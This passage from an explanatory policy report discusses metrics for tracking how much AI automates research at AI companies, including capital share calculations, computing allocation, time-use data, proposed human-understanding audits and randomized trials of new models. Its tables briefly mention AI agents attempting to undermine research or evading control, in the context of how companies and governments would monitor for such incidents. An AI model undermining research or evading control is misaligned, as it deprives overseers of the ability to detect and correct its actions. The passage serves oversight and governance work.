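| Defects in AI's work | Sample AI's output and count the faults, by how closely people reviewed it | A narrow definition of a fault; less searching | Companies |
| Subversion incidents | Count and grade real attempts by AI to undermine research | Weak monitoring finds fewer attempts | Companies, for governments in confidence |
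| Number and performance of researchers | Count them by team and seniority; use pay or computing budgets as a proxy for performance | New job titles; ordinary hiring cycles | Companies; outsiders, from sites such as LinkedIn |
| Distribution of computing | Divide all operations among training, experiments, internal use of AI and customers | The company relabels jobs | Companies, for governments in confidence; outsiders, roughly |
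| Capital share of research spending | Divide research computing costs by all research spending | Chip prices; accounting choices | Companies, for governments in confidence |
| Permission lists | List what AI may do with and without human approval | Practice differs from the written rules | Companies |

Chan and colleagues consider the capital share one of the easiest to produce, since companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes:

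capital share = research computing costs ÷ total research spending × 100

Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing for research, $3 billion on staff and $1 billion on other research costs. Its capital share is 60%. A year later it runs thousands of AI agents as researchers and spends $12 billion on computing, with its other costs unchanged. The share is now 75%.

But a company that bought one much larger training run would report the same 75%, even though AI did no more of its research than before. A 50% rise in chip prices alone would lift the share from 60% to 69%. A company could hide the change by starting to count $4 billion of staff share awards as a labour cost, which would bring the share back down to 60%. A regulator would have to set the accounting rules before the first report and leave them unchanged.

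How a company divides its computing helps to separate these explanations. If AI is doing more of the research, the company should use more computing to run models internally, relative to what it uses to run them for customers. For example, if internal use grows from 5% to 15% of all computing while customer use stays at 40%, the ratio triples. Growth in the company's business alone wouldn't have that effect. But if a model came to need only a third as much computing to run, it could do three times as much research without changing the ratio, so a low ratio doesn't prove that automation has stalled. Chan and colleagues rate this metric as highly sensitive because it shows rivals how productive a company's research is.

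Data on how researchers spend their time would replace Kwa's guess that they used to spend half of it coding. If a researcher who once spent 20 hours a week writing code now spends 5 hours writing it and 15 directing and checking AI, that is direct evidence of automation. The same data would be poor evidence of oversight, because someone can leave AI-written code on the screen without reading it. Employees may also object to software that monitors their screens.

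These metrics are more informative together. Chan and colleagues would worry if AI's role in important decisions and the defects in its work both increased, because the company would then be relying more on AI while it was failing more.

Even honestly reported figures could fail to show a takeoff. Suppose that researchers spend half their time choosing which ideas to pursue, and AI learns to do everything else instantly. Research could become at most twice as fast, because people would still have to make the choices. If AI learned to choose well too, that limit would disappear, but the share of tasks that are automated might rise by only a few percentage points.

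Most of the data would also come from the companies themselves, which might understate automation for fear that governments would intervene. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations run the surveys with a standard method and check companies' results, and an embedded evaluator could do both.

### Numbers that don't trigger anything

Bodkin and colleagues noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has tied its published metrics to limits on its work. Claude could lead 50% or 90% of Anthropic's research next year without the company breaking any promise about that number. Companies do set thresholds in their safety policies, but they don't define them using these metrics. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement, for instance, applies when a model helps as much as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. None of OpenAI's published figures shows directly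 whether a model has reached that level.

There is a case against hard thresholds. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one researcher warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. Companies could also adjust their accounts to stay just below a fixed capital share. A threshold that only triggered an outside review would be less tempting to evade than one that stopped the work, and an error in setting it would do less harm.

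Bodkin and colleagues propose a threshold for human understanding instead. Auditors would choose a research project at short notice and question the people responsible, who would not be allowed to use AI to answer. If nobody could explain how the work was designed and how it behaved, the company would have to stop the project until somebody could. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of all projects would fail an audit. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the company's.

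Nobody has tried this yet. It would show whether people at the company still understood the research that was making AI improve, but a government couldn't use it to learn how fast AI is improving.

### What the companies don't know either

METR's interviews suggest that nobody at Anthropic knows exactly how much AI speeds up its research, even though the staff interviewed see more of the company's work than any regulator does. Brinsa reports that they had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

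Both could be describing their own teams accurately. To know how much AI contributed overall, they would need to know how fast the same company would have moved without it, and no record can show that. Counting what people produce doesn't measure AI's contribution either. A reader replying to Kwa's post on code output said AI lets people test product ideas faster and more cheaply, but they find good ones about as often as before.

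METR (2026) gave a related reason for discounting Anthropic's staff survey. Its earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Companies may even be losing knowledge they once had. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. In experiments the paper cites, programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average. If this is typical, as AI does more of the research, the people a government might question will know less about that research.

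This doesn't excuse the secrecy, because companies do have answers to many of the questions that a government would ask.

| Question | Does the company know? | What would help a government |
|---|---|---|
| When did staff get the newest model, and how did it score? | Yes | A duty to report |
| How does the company divide its computing? | Largely, though it may not sort jobs into comparable categories | A duty to report, with standard categories |
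| What does the company expect its next model to do? | It has forecasts, which may be wrong | Confidential access, and a later check against results |
| How do researchers spend their time? | Probably only in part | A duty to measure |
| How often have AI agents evaded control? | Only the cases it noticed | Better monitoring and outside tests |
| How fast would research go without AI? | No | Experiments |
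| Do gains on well-specified tasks carry over to messier work? | No | Research |

Anthropic also has more relevant data than its staff's disagreement might suggest. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration that the public cannot see. METR found such evidence informative enough to reach a conclusion, even though it had several plausible interpretations. A company can therefore honestly say it doesn't know the answer when sharing its data could still narrow the range of plausible answers a good deal.

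A disclosure law would do little to answer questions that the companies themselves can't answer. Measuring AI's effect on research speed, for example, requires an experiment. In the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's productivity claims, Greenblatt judged that better evidence would be hard but feasible to get.

A company could, for example, give a new internal model to a random half of its researchers for two weeks while the others kept the old one. If the new model made people 1.5 times as fast, the delay would reduce the company's research output over those two weeks by a sixth, equivalent to a little over two days' work. The results would be noisy, because research projects differ so much and many take longer than two weeks. Each experiment would measure only the gain from one model to the next, but a company could repeat it with each new model and multiply the gains. Four successive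 gains of 1.3 times, for instance, would make researchers almost three times as fast.
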